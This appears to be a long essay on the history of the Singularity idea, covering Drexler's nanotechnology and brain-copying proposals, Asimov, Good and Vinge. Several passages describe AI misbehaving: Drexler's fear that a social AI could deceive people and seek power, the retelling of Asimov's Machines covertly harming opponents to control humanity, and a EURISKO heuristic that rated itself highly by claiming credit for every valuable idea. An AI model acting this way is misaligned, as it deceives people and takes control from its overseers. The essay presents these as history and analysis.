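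Repairing DNA calls for a different reference, because each person's sequence is unique. Drexler's solution was to compare copies from several cells and use the letter that most of them share at each position. Suppose that each copy has one wrong letter in a million, and that the errors are independent. With three copies, the chance that two are wrong at a given position is about 3 in 10<sup>12</sup>. In a third of these cases, the two errors match, and the machine picks the wrong letter. In the others, all three letters differ and the machine has to guess, which it gets wrong two times out of three. The overall failure rate is 2.33 in 10<sup>12</sup>, the figure Drexler gives in his notes. Over the three billion letters of a human genome, that is less than one error in a hundred genomes. With five copies, the rate falls to 4.44 in 10<sup>18</sup>.

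The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. Cells that descend from one mutated ancestor all inherit its mutation, so the machines would have to sample cells that are only distantly related. Drexler also noted that immune cells edit some of their own genes as they develop and would need special rules. *A Cryopreservation Revival Scenario Using Molecular Nanotechnology* (Merkle and Freitas, 2008) proposes a cruder method, in which a robot would dock with the cell's nucleus, reach in with an arm and swap the old chromosomes for new ones.

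Drexler also had to show that repairs would be fast enough and would not overheat the patient. A mammalian cell can build a complete copy of itself in a few hours, and even the most extensive repair should not involve much more work than that. He concluded that machines filling a few per cent of a cell could finish in days or weeks. The cell would have room for them, since some brain cells keep working even when a waste product called lipofuscin fills more than ten per cent of their volume. Young animals also rebuild their tissues quickly as they grow, without overheating, and he thought that at worst the patient might sweat for a week.

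Biology offers a comparison for each of these engineering estimates, but not for the software. Drexler admitted that versatile repair machines "seem easier to build than to program", because the programs must describe hundreds of kinds of cells and hundreds of thousands of kinds of molecules. He argued that even if this work would take scientists a million years, artificial intelligence running a million times faster would finish it in one. He added that molecular experiments would speed up by a similar factor. But some biological research can't be sped up this way. A researcher studying how a repaired mouse ages must wait for it to age, and mice live about two years.

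### Ageing as a repair problem

With such machines, medicine could aim to restore healthy structure instead of fighting one disease after another. Drexler argued that a liver can go wrong in far more ways than it can be healthy. Once biologists had described the healthy forms, repair machines could find and correct any differences, even those caused by an unknown poison. He thought the machines could also repair the effects of ageing, such as brittle bones, wrinkled skin and poor memory, which he attributed to damaged molecules, chemical imbalances and misplaced structures.

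Drexler argued that cells could be repaired better than they repair themselves, even though hundreds of millions of years of evolution have not produced an animal that stays young. Natural selection would not necessarily have produced better repair, he said, because it favours genes that spread, and long life often does little to spread them. A rat that put its energy into careful self-repair would grow more slowly and might be eaten before it bred. The biologist Peter Medawar had already pointed out that because most wild animals die young, a gene that helps the many young will spread even if it harms the few old.

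The reply explains why bodies could be better maintained than they are, but it doesn't show that a repairer can tell damage from a useful feature. Drexler noted, for example, that some cells seem to count their divisions and stop after a certain number, which prevents old tissue from renewing itself but also limits the growth of tumours. He wanted to reset the count. That would remove a defence against cancer, so the machines would have to find and destroy cancer cells for as long as the patient lived.

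Treating ageing as damage is therefore a reasonable research programme, and some of the damage, such as cross-linking, is well defined. The promise that people could keep youthful health "almost as long as they please" goes much further, because it requires biologists to specify a healthy state for every tissue and all the repairs to be compatible with one another.

Drexler offered a timetable for rejuvenation that he called a guess. Someone aged thirty in the mid-1980s could expect to live into the 2030s without any medical advances. Ordinary progress and early cell repair might extend that person's life into the 2040s or 2050s, when true rejuvenation could be available. In 2026 that person is about seventy, and nobody has built a cell repair machine of the kind he described.

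### Preserving patients until repair exists

Drexler proposed what he called biostasis for people who would die before cell repair machines existed. Doctors of his day needed living tissue because they could only help it heal itself, but a machine that rebuilt cells would need only the cells' structure. If doctors could stop decay soon after the heart failed, a patient could wait for decades, and the machines could then also repair any damage from the preservation.

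He thought suitable methods already existed. To prepare tissue for the electron microscope, biologists pump in glutaraldehyde, a short molecule with a reactive group at each end that ties neighbouring proteins together. In vitrification, other chemicals replace much of the water in a cell, so that it cools into a glass without forming ice. Researchers had stored vitrified mouse embryos in liquid nitrogen and grown healthy mice from them. Simple freezing might also be enough. The physics teacher Robert Ettinger had proposed it in 1962 in a book that started the cryonics movement, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them.

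Drexler told the Lake Tahoe meeting that he had looked into freezing as a student and decided that its advocates were probably "a bunch of crazies". Years later, after he had become convinced that molecular machines could repair cells, he opened Ettinger's book and found that Ettinger had already suggested repairing them molecule by molecule. Drexler said that if he were in storage, he would ask to stay there until good cell repair machines existed, to avoid waking as "a very sick mammal" with a damaged brain.

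Preserving patients for later repair depends on whether their memories survive in a stable form. Drexler cited experiments in which learning visibly changed the size and structure of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and noted that the brain's electrical activity can stop completely without erasing most memories. Walle Nauta, a neuroanatomist at MIT, agreed that long-term memories probably correspond to changes in the number and distribution of proteins in nerve cells. Gene Brown, who headed the university's biology department, agreed that artificial molecular machines might one day separate and repair cross-linked proteins. Drexler had consulted both men without mentioning the medical implications, to avoid an emotional reaction, so their statements support two of his premises, but neither man endorsed preserving patients.

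The usual objection to cryonics is that nobody has shown that it works. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, no complex organism has ever been revived after the full procedure. Drexler answered that a demonstration is impossible until repair machines exist, and that patients cannot wait for one because the alternative is certain decay. This is a fair defence of taking the gamble, but it does little to establish the odds of success. Researchers can examine preserved brains to see how much of the fine structure survives, but they can't yet tell whether that is enough to recover a person.

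In *Will Cryonics Work?*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle puts the chance of cryonics succeeding at 85 per cent or more. That figure assumes that the preservation is good, that the future is not dystopian, and that molecular nanotechnology and the means of revival develop roughly as expected. Most of a sceptic's doubts concern those assumptions. Estimates of the wait have varied. In 1986 Drexler guessed three to ten decades, while *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), Merkle's short paper, refers to the medical facilities of the late 21st or 22nd century.

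### From repairing a brain to reading it

A preserved patient could lose most organs without permanent harm, since doctors might grow new ones from the patient's own cells. The brain is an exception because its connections record one person's life. A database could describe a healthy synapse, but it would not contain the pattern of connections between a particular person's nerve cells. The repair machines would have to work that out from the damaged tissue. In Drexler's example of a stroke, machines could restore the tissue along with its memories and skills if its structure survived. Otherwise, they could grow new tissue but could not recover the lost memories.

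Merkle (1994) describes a frozen brain as a collection of atoms in the wrong places, and estimates how much memory it would take to record the position of every one. He allows 100 bits for each atom and assumes that storing a bit takes ten atoms, so the record would need a thousand atoms for every atom in the brain. Since a brain has a volume of just over a litre, the memory would fill just over a cubic metre. A more efficient code he mentions, at 24.5 bits per atom, would reduce this to about a quarter of a cubic metre.

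This is an upper limit, because no repair could use more detail than the position of every atom. The calculation covers only storage. To read the atoms' positions, Drexler had proposed "disassemblers", machines that would take an object apart a few atoms at a time and record each layer. Not everyone in cryonics thought such complete control was necessary. Alcor's *“Realistic” Scenario for Nanotechnological Repair of the Frozen Human Brain* (1991) proposes large structural repairs at between about −100 and −30 °C. Most of the work inside the cells would come later, at higher temperatures, and would rely partly on the cells' ability to assemble and repair themselves.

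*Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) lists three ways to revive a cryonics patient. Machines could repair the brain tissue in place. They could scan it and use the information to restore a biological brain. Or they could upload the patient by scanning the tissue and producing a whole brain emulation, a program that does what the brain did. Both scanning methods need the same information about the patient, so technology developed to revive frozen patients would also go much of the way toward running minds on computers.

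After the scan, the routes differ in how much people must understand about the brain. If machines put the molecules of a living brain back where they belong, it will work according to the laws of physics, whether or not anyone understands how. But a program simulating the brain does only what its programmers have included, so they must know how nerve cells behave from moment to moment and which details they can safely ignore.

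The memory needed to model a brain depends greatly on the level of detail. In a note to *Engines of Creation*, Drexler sketches a model brain with a tiny computer for each of about a quadrillion synapses. Each computer has some 280 kilobytes of memory, for a total of about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits. Merkle's record of every atom would take roughly 10<sup>28</sup> bits, several million times as many. Drexler thought his allowance was "far more than enough" for a synapse. The hardware figures are engineering estimates, but that judgement about biology was only an assertion, and molecular engineering could not settle it without experiments on real brains.

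Improving a brain would require still more knowledge. Drexler compared the mind to a novel and the brain to the paper it is printed on, since repairing the paper does not improve a bad plot. Machines could restore a damaged brain even if no one understood its thoughts. The same tools could alter synapses, and in his 1985 talk Drexler named mind-control systems among the dangers. But people would still need to know which changes to synapses would make a person more intelligent. Ray Kurzweil later imagined nanobots that would extend the brain from inside, which would require the same knowledge. Uploading could make that knowledge easier to acquire, since an experimenter could alter one copy of an emulation and keep another unchanged.

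Some cryonicists, including Ettinger, doubted that every form of revival would preserve the person. A perfect simulation of a brain might not be conscious, and even a conscious one might be only a copy of someone who had died. This doubt could be decisive for a patient hoping to wake up. It matters much less for the Singularity, because an emulation that reasoned as well as the original could design machines and do research whether or not it was the same person.

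## How nanotechnology was supposed to produce machine intelligence

Copying one person's brain was not the only way Drexler thought molecular machines could lead to thinking ones. In "Thinking Machines", the fifth chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argues that assemblers would make artificial intelligence (AI) extremely fast and that fast AI would then speed up the rest of technology. The chapter ranges over biology, philosophy and engineering, but its argument comes down to six premises:

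1. Minds arose from mindless matter by natural processes, so engineers can in principle build them from other materials.
2. To speed up technology, a machine must be good at engineering, but it need not resemble a person.
3. Computers already do some design work, and programmers can extend it.
4. If programmers can't work out how to write a general intelligence, engineers can copy the structure of the brain instead.
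5. Assemblers could build a brainlike device that runs about a million times faster than a brain.
6. Experiments would not hold such machines back much, because assemblers would speed up experiments too.

Drexler concludes that many fields of technology will quickly advance to the limits set by natural law. His argument requires only one of two possible sources of software, better design programs or a copied brain.

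Drexler supports the claim that minds are natural processes with examples of simple creatures. Some bacteria swim straight while conditions improve and tumble off in a random direction when conditions worsen. Flatworms learn by trial and error which way to turn in a T-shaped maze. Other animals, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out, can test an action in an internal model of the world before risking it. In every case, behaviour or ideas vary and the useful ones survive, and a computer can run the same kind of process. This makes machine intelligence possible in principle but doesn't show how to build it.

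### Technical AI and social AI

Drexler distinguishes two kinds of AI, though he allows that one system could combine them. Technical AI deals with the physical world, and work on it leads toward automated engineering and scientific research. Social AI deals with human minds, and work on it leads toward machines that could pass the Turing test. In that test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell them apart.

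Drexler thought technical AI would speed up technology more than AI that could pass for human in conversation, because new technology depends on design. A program that can design a better molecular motor is useful even if it can't hold a conversation. Technical AI might also be easier to build, since a machine that passes Turing's test must imitate specifically human knowledge, such as how a person's mouth tastes in the morning.

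Technical AI also let Drexler avoid a philosophical dispute. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Hubert Dreyfus had argued that nobody could program a digital computer to do everything a human mind does. Drexler found the argument loosely reasoned and replied that even if Dreyfus was right, engineering design did not need what Dreyfus considered genuine intelligence.

In the mid-1980s, engineers already used programs for some of this work. Designing a chip had once taken many months, but an engineer could now often give a specification to a program called a silicon compiler and get back a detailed design ready for manufacture. However, such programs used only the knowledge people had put into them and did not learn from one design to the next.

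Drexler's main example of a program that did learn was EURISKO, by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose what to explore and how, to find patterns in the results, and to propose new heuristics and rate old ones. Lenat gave it two hundred pages of rules for *Traveller TCS*, a war game between futuristic fleets, along with a program that simulated battles. EURISKO designed fleets and tested them in the simulator all night, and in the morning Lenat culled the designs and gave the program some help. Other players laughed at the resulting fleet because it looked so strange, but it won every round of the 1981 national tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a very different fleet.

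These victories are good evidence that a program can help find designs that experienced people have missed, but weaker evidence that it can do so alone, since Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit. The game also suited the method, because its rules were complete and a simulator could score any fleet. And EURISKO could go wrong. One heuristic it generated reached the highest possible rating by listing itself as co-discoverer of every valuable idea.

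Molecular design has some of the same advantages, because the physics is well known. Drexler expected programs like EURISKO to invent molecular machines by testing designs in simulations, though the designs would be only as good as the simulations. Engineers would at first work with the programs, and later only set goals and choose among the solutions. This would bring assemblers sooner and add to the designs prepared for them through design-ahead.

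Social AI worried Drexler for a different reason. A machine that could pass the Turing test would have to understand people well enough to deceive them, and it might plot to get more information and power. He called a system with both technical and social ability, and control of assemblers, energy and materials, a "genie machine". It would make whatever people asked for, and he took the Arabian legends about genies as a warning.

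### Copying the brain's pattern

Drexler was less confident about general intelligence than about assemblers. He felt as sure that protein design would lead to assemblers as thoughtful engineers had been, decades before Sputnik, that rockets could reach the Moon. But he thought that programming a machine to equal human abilities would take new science, which put it "beyond firm projection", so he looked for a way to build one that did not depend on new ideas about thought.

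Drexler proposed imitating the brain's neurons, or nerve cells. Molecular machines the size of viruses would study the brain, molecule by molecule where necessary. Once engineers knew how neurons work, they could build faster devices that interact in the same way and connect them in the same pattern. He thought engineers could copy the brain's patterns without understanding their higher organisation, much as a photocopier copies a page of text.

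He wrote that this approach "seems guaranteed to work", which is too strong, because engineers would still need to find out which features of a neuron matter.

This method would also require nanotechnology to come before AI, because the tools for mapping the brain are products of molecular technology. Design programs do not require nanotechnology first, since they can run on ordinary computers.

The device Drexler describes has an electronic switch in place of each synapse. Assemblers sit next to each switch, along with a nanocomputer, one of the tiny mechanical computers he also planned for cell repair. The nanocomputers would respond to patterns of activity by directing the assemblers to rebuild the switches, much as learning rebuilds synapses.

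Drexler estimated the size of the device by adding up the volumes of its parts. The quadrillion nanocomputers, at 0.0003 cubic micrometres each, would take up 0.3 cubic centimetres, and he allowed the same again for memory. A brain about the size of a ten-centimetre cube has a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres. The device's wires would be a hundred times thinner than nerve fibres, with a ten-thousandth of their cross-section, and about ten times shorter, because the device would be one centimetre across. They would therefore fill 0.01 cubic centimetres. The total is a little over 0.6 cubic centimetres, so Drexler thought one cubic centimetre would be ample.

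### A million times faster

A synapse takes thousandths of a second to respond to a signal. An experimental transistor that Drexler cites from 1984 switched in about 12 trillionths of a second, nearly a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Drexler estimated that a brainlike electronic device would therefore run about a million times faster than a brain, with signal speed as the limit. In the one-centimetre version, signals would travel only a tenth as far, which would raise the figure to ten million.

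The need to remove heat might lower the average speed, so Drexler described a more conservative machine that would run a million times faster than a brain and give off a million times as much heat. It would be a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels lined with circuits. Cables would supply 15 megawatts. A high-pressure pipe as wide as the block would force water through the channels, and three tons of boiling-hot water would come out every minute.

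These figures are consistent with one another. A brain that used 15 watts, slightly less than the usual estimate, would use 15 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. Three tons of water a minute would carry off that much heat if the water entered at about room temperature and left near boiling point. But the cooling would be difficult, because the water would have to move at about ten metres per second through a pipe eight centimetres wide, and faster still inside the block. Each cubic centimetre of the machine would release tens of kilowatts, hundreds of times as much as the same volume of a typical nuclear power reactor's core.

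Drexler suspected that he had overestimated the heat. All else being equal, a wire whose signals run a million times faster must carry a million times the current. Heating rises with the square of the current, so it would increase a trillionfold. But copper conducts about forty million times as well as a neuron, which reduces the increase to a factor of 25,000. He also calculated that a tiny mechanical relay could switch with less than a hundred electronvolts, whereas a neuron uses over a billion each time it fires.

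At a million times human speed, a year of thought takes about 32 seconds, because a year has 31.6 million seconds. Drexler gives ten seconds for a year of design work, since his human engineer works only eight hours a day. Continuous thought at that speed would add up as follows:

| Time on the clock | Thinking time for the machine |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.6 days |
| 32 seconds | 1 year |
| 1 hour | 114 years |
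| 1 day | 2,700 years |
| 1 year | 1 million years |

In ten seconds, the machine would use about 42 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which Drexler valued at about a dollar. Even at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about four dollars, compared with tens of thousands for a year of an engineer's work.

Drexler expected development to go beyond a single mind. The computer scientist John McCarthy had pointed out that if engineers could put the equivalent of a human mind in a metal skull, they could put ten thousand cooperating minds in a building. Drexler added that a large power plant could run each of them at ten thousand times human speed. Together they would do as much thinking as a hundred million people who never slept. At 15 watts for a mind running at normal speed, this would take 1.5 gigawatts.

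### The loop between assemblers and design

In Drexler's scenario, design programs on ordinary computers help engineers develop molecular technology before any assemblers exist. Assemblers then build far faster computers, and automated design systems running on them do centuries of work in an hour. Some of that work goes into better assemblers and computers, and the cycle repeats. Drexler expected "a great upward leap" in the rate of technological advance.

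Foresight's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* proposes a more modest version of the loop, in which machines without the full range of human cognition design products thousands of times faster than teams of engineers. Nanofactories would in turn make computers thousands of times more powerful and thousands of times cheaper, so progress in nanotechnology and in AI would be "mutually accelerating".

The loop resembles I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, except that each round also depends on manufacturing. Most of the gain in speed would come in the first round, because signals in the first assembler-built computers would already travel at a good fraction of the speed of light. No later design could make them another million times faster, though later computers could still be smaller, cooler and more numerous. Drexler expected progress in many fields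 to end on a "lofty plateau" once technology reached the limits of natural law.

Experiments could slow the loop before then. Drexler accepted that they would, but he thought people overestimated the delay. Engineers test a new alloy because they can't predict how it will behave after ten million bends, when tiny cracks depend on exactly how the metal was processed. They could calculate much more about a material if they knew where every atom was. When a test was still necessary, an AI system could design the apparatus in seconds and assemblers could build it in minutes, if it was no bigger than a cell. The system could also run a million experiments at once.

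That answer works for small experiments on fast processes, but even a few slow experiments would greatly limit the overall speed-up. Suppose a project takes ten years, including one year of tests that nobody can hurry, such as a flight to another planet. If everything else becomes a million times faster, the project still takes a year and about five minutes, so the overall speed-up is only about tenfold. For a speed-up of a thousand, the slow tests would have to take less than four days of the original ten years. Running many tests at once doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the one before.

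This problem would affect computers and assemblers least, because their parts are small and work quickly. The loop could therefore run fast while medicine and spaceflight advanced more slowly. But a ten-minute wait for new apparatus would last 19 years in the machine's time, so building and testing would limit the loop's speed.

The other obstacle is software that does not yet exist. A faster computer can try more designs, but it helps little if the program has no way to represent a good one. Lenat thought EURISKO's most serious shortcoming was its limited ability to develop new representations for new information. Copying a brain would avoid having to write a design program from scratch, but the copy might still need an education. At a million times normal speed, twenty years of learning would take about ten and a half minutes, provided the lessons arrived that fast too.

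In comments he added to his essay in 2003, Vinge called a similar problem the strongest argument against the possibility of the Singularity. People might build computers with enough raw power and still be unable to organise the parts into something superhuman. He proposed a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software rises, at most, with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under that law, a millionfold increase in hardware speed, from a billion operations per second to a quadrillion, would make software at most two thirds more effective.

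### Vinge's fast dog

Even if the software worked, speed might not be enough for a Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) calls a mind that thinks like a human but much faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve a better kind of mind, though he found it hard to say what that would be like. He doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours.

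Drexler's sapphire block would be weakly superhuman if it ran a copy of a human mind, but his argument about technology needs nothing more. A dog couldn't do engineering however fast its mind ran. People can, and they build on one another's results. A machine that did centuries of their work in an hour could transform technology using only ideas that people could have had. Vinge's objection would matter more if the important inventions were as far beyond people as calculus is beyond a dog. That may be true of some inventions, but people have already described assemblers and nanocomputers.

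Vinge also suggests how a weakly superhuman mind might become a stronger one. He adds in parentheses that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast, "we might see something different". Assemblers at every switch would make Drexler's device easy to rewire, and researchers thinking a million times faster than people would have plenty of time to look for improvements. But they would still have to discover which changes make a mind more intelligent, and speed would help only if human-level researchers could find the answer.

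Copied human minds running at high speed might not last long enough to find what they were looking for. Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman being would "burn out" in a few weeks of outside time, which is tens of thousands of years of thought at a million times human speed. A design program with no human personality would not have this problem.

### Still waiting for new ideas

In a 2006 letter, Drexler conceded that machine intelligence still needed new ideas, even though computer power had grown 10,000-fold since *Engines of Creation*. This was consistent with his 1986 warning that general AI would need new science, and it did not refute his plan to copy the brain, because nobody had the molecular tools to do that. But it counts against any reading of the chapter in which AI needs only faster hardware. AI later advanced rapidly on conventional chips.

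Drexler's later work on AI is closer to his idea of technical AI than to the artificial brain. Drexler (2018) argued in a London talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, that early discussions of advanced AI relied on ideas about human thinking because the AI of the time was rudimentary. He wanted people to reason instead from existing systems, some of which already outperformed people at certain tasks. His 2019 report of the same title, published by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford University, treats AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks for people. It describes some of them as "quite unlike minds".

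## Asimov's intellectual revolution and Good's intelligence explosion

In Drexler's scenario, a new way of arranging matter leads to machines that think a million times faster than people. An older line of thought starts from machine intelligence itself. Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), a biochemist and one of the best-known science-fiction writers of his century, expected computers to take over routine mental work and free people to be creative. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War, expected computers to design better computers, which would surpass human intelligence.

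### A phrase with no known source

"Intellectual revolution" is a fair name for what Asimov expected, but he isn't known to have used the phrase. It doesn't appear in the five essays on computers and work that Asimov (1987) collected in *On the Past, Present & Future*, and no later writer seems to have credited him with it. He wrote or edited about 500 books, so he may have used it elsewhere.

Some of Asimov's own phrases come close to "intellectual revolution". In the essays he writes of a "computer revolution" and of a "total revolution in our notions of education". Jezebel's *That time Isaac Asimov predicted Facebook, Google, Wikipedia and YouTube* describes a 1989 magazine piece in which he called the computer the "fourth revolution" in communication, after speech, writing and the printing press. The Marginalian's *Visions of the Future* (2011) quotes a television pilot, recorded about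 1990, in which he said that earlier machines had only saved human muscles, while the computer could "substitute, at least in part, the human brain". The computer scientist Eugene Fiume said on the radio station KRWG that a 1983 essay of Asimov's predicted that computers would replace "low-level intellectual work" so that people could move on to higher kinds.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already compared muscle and mind in *Cybernetics* (1948), where he wrote that the first industrial revolution devalued the human arm and that the next would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Asimov was much more hopeful than Wiener, who feared that ordinary people would then have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for.

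### Machines for dull mental work

In "Work Changes Its Meaning", Asimov describes three great changes in work. Farming replaced hunting and gathering and brought hard daily labour. The Industrial Revolution then gave the heaviest labour to engines but left people with jobs that needed eyes, ears and judgement, such as typing or running a sewing machine. These jobs were too simple to keep a mind fresh, but no machine could do them. The third change began when the microchip of the 1970s made computers cheap enough to use for these jobs.

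Asimov expected two problems. Workers who lost their jobs would need retraining or support, and there would be too few educated people to fill the new jobs. He thought the first problem would last about one generation, because schools would prepare the next one for the computer age. He expected computers themselves to solve the second. Anyone with a home terminal connected to a computerised library could follow their curiosity at their own pace, much like children whose families could afford a private tutor.

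Asimov's main evidence was the history of reading. Scholars had once assumed that only a few people could master it, and mass schooling proved them wrong. He expected that with home computers, creativity would also turn out not to be limited to a few. This revolution would make people, rather than machines, cleverer and give humanity "greater intellectual depth and variety" than ever before.

The estimate of one generation assumes that computers will take over only routine work. If they learn the new jobs too, people will have to keep retraining, and eventually there may be no jobs left to retrain for. Vinge (1993) expected automation to replace "higher and higher level jobs" and leave the truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. He considered this a symptom of the approaching Singularity.

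### Computers that rule and computers that build computers

Asimov's fiction went further than his essays. His robots and computers obey the Three Laws of Robotics: they must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey orders that don't conflict with this, and must protect themselves when the other two laws allow it. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines run the world economy under these laws in 2052. As Deseret News recounts in a 2026 article, they have ended famine, waste and unemployment, but small errors have begun to appear, mostly hurting members of a movement that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate, because the Machines have concluded that humanity needs them and are protecting it by weakening their opponents. Calvin finds this wonderful, but the world's elected leader finds it horrible.

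People in the story have lost control of their future without any sudden leap in technology. Calvin argues that people can't know what is ultimately good for humanity, because only the Machines can weigh all the factors.

In the story, mathematicians spent years designing an artificial brain that could help them calculate a more complicated one, then used the second brain to design a third, and reached the Machines after ten such steps. Asimov had described computers helping to design better computers 15 years before Good's paper. But people took part in every step, and nothing in the story suggests that the steps came faster over time.

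In Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), computers come to design their own successors. In 2061, two technicians ask a giant computer whether anything can stop the universe from running down, and it answers that it has insufficient data. Later generations put the same question to ever more powerful computers over trillions of years. Once humanity has spread across many galaxies, each computer spends a million years or more gathering the data it needs to design and build the next. The last computer finds the answer after all the stars have died and human minds have merged with it, and it uses the answer to begin a new universe.

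This is self-improvement, but it is too slow to call an explosion, because each computer works for three times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

### Why a better mind might design a better mind

In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than the people who had designed it. Given the same task and resources, it should produce a better machine than they did, and therefore one better than itself. That machine would be a better designer still and could repeat the process. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

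The argument works best if human design skill produced the first machine. If engineers had copied a brain without understanding it, as Drexler proposed, the copy might surpass them at ordinary engineering and still not know how to improve a brain.

A series of better machines also doesn't have to lead to an explosion. If the first redesign takes two years and each new machine works twice as fast as the one before, the next redesigns take one year, six months, three months and so on, and any number of them fit into four years. But if the easy improvements come first, so that the first redesign makes the machine 10 per cent better, the second 5 per cent, the third 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines keep improving but never become more than about 21 per cent better than the original. Both series fit Good's premises. Which one is closer to the truth depends on how quickly design problems get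 harder as machines get better at solving them. Good's argument does not settle that, so his word "unquestionably" is too strong.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

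### Asimov's case against a runaway

About 20 years later, Asimov discussed the same possibility in an essay called "Should We Fear the Computer?", without mentioning Good. He imagined a computer that designs one better than itself, which designs one better still, and so on. In this scenario, people become slaves before they realise they are in danger. He wrote that he had used the idea in fiction, though his runaway computers were always benevolent. He didn't think it would happen in real life.

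Asimov began by arguing that the brain was too hard to match. By his count it has ten billion neurons, each connected to between 100 and 100,000 others, and nobody knew how it worked. A computer could do only what programmers could break down into simple arithmetic. People could recognise the letter A in a thousand different handwritings, but they couldn't explain how, so they couldn't program a computer to do it.

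This assumes that programmers must understand a skill before a machine can have it. A program that learns from examples avoids the problem, and in the 1990s banks began using such programs to read handwritten cheques. Asimov considered a computer that learned for itself and worked on principles nobody fully understood, but he doubted that anyone would want to build one. He compared it to a walking machine. Engineers can make machines that walk, but wheels are simpler and more useful. He thought an artificial human brain would take enormous effort and be a poor substitute for the brains that people produce "by the billions in the ordinary way".

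The comparison could also weaken his argument. A car is useful because it moves differently from a person and much faster. A machine might likewise design computers differently from a person and much better, which would be enough for runaway growth in machine intelligence.

His last argument was that progress would be slow enough for people to notice the danger and "pull the plug". He worried more that they would pull it too early, out of foolish suspicion, and lose a helper they needed. But pulling the plug works only if everyone who has such a machine agrees to do it. Vinge thought they would not, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first.

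Good therefore explained why progress would speed up, which Asimov had not done. The computers in "The Last Question" surpass their makers in every way, yet they still take a million years to design the next model. But Asimov thought much harder about what would happen to people. Good dealt with that only by requiring that the machine be "docile", while Asimov wrote about unemployment, schools and politics, and explored in his robot stories how machines can follow their rules exactly and still behave in ways nobody wanted.

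### Quotation, mention and resemblance

Judging by what later writers quoted and acknowledged, Good contributed far more to the modern idea of the Singularity than Asimov did. Quotations and acknowledgements are better evidence of influence than resemblance, which doesn't show that one idea came from another. A quotation shows that the later writer had read the earlier one, and an explicit acknowledgement can show what he borrowed.

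In his 1993 essay, Vinge quoted Good's argument at length and credited him with having "captured the essence of the runaway". He complained only that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge thought an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

In his essay, Vinge gave Asimov's Laws as an example of rules that designers might build into a superhuman mind. He argued that any rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. Even so, he found "the Asimov dream" wonderful, since it promised a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities.

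When the essay appeared in *Whole Earth Review* later that year, Vinge kept the long quotation from Good and gave its source in a numbered reference. He cut Asimov's name from the main text, leaving only "Runaround", the 1942 story that first set out the Three Laws, in a list of other sources at the end.

The quotation shows that Vinge knew Good's argument by 1993, but not that he had it in mind when he first spoke of a Singularity in 1982. He may have started thinking along these lines independently. His story "Bookworm, Run!", listed in the SF Encyclopedia, came out in March 1966, soon after Good's paper, and is about a chimpanzee whose mind is linked to a computer.

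The connection between Asimov and Good is weaker still. In a passage that Vinge left out of his quotation, Good remarked that people seldom made his point outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. He named no author there, and he may have drawn on sources other than Asimov. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas about AI risk lists a 1948 text by John von Neumann as a precursor of the intelligence explosion. Von Neumann had suggested that simple machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, but that machines above a certain level of complexity could build equally or more complex ones. The timeline also cites Asimov, but under the separate problem of giving machines the right values.

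Later histories of the Singularity name different precursors. Smart (2001), in *What is the Singularity?*, calls Good's paper perhaps the first clear published account of the idea. He also includes Feynman, Drexler, Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, but not Asimov. Scaruffi (2018), in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, lists Moravec in 1978, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Minsky in 1994. The last two dates are too late to mark the idea's origin, since Vinge published his *Omni* article in 1983 and his main essay in 1993.

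Asimov's most popular books describe the kind of future that the Singularity rules out. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* points out that Asimov's *Foundation* trilogy is set many thousands of years from now, yet its people and societies are much like ours. Many later science-fiction writers have been unwilling to look more than 20 years ahead. In his foreword to Drexler's book, Minsky named Asimov among the science-fiction writers who had been best at predicting the future, but did not credit him with any part of the book's argument.

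Early work can seem more influential in hindsight than it was. The anthropologist Chris Toumey concluded that Feynman was not the father of nanotechnology, although many accounts call him that because of his 1959 talk. Toumey counted how often scientists cited the talk and asked leading researchers whether it had influenced them. He found very few citations in the first 20 years and a sharp rise only in the early 1990s, after Drexler's book had made the subject popular. Heinrich Rohrer, who shared a Nobel Prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can show and move single atoms, told Toumey that he and his co-inventor Gerd Binnig had not heard of the talk when they built the microscope. Drexler was an exception, and began his 1981 paper with the talk. "The Last Question" likewise looks like an early story about the Singularity to readers who already know Good's argument, but there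 is no evidence that Good or Vinge took the idea from it.

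## What Vinge took from Drexler and what he rejected

Drexler's influence on Vinge is easier to establish than any influence from Asimov, because Vinge names Drexler in his 1993 essay, praises him and argues with him. But Vinge never accepted that molecular nanotechnology would amount to a Singularity without superhuman minds.

### Before *Engines of Creation*

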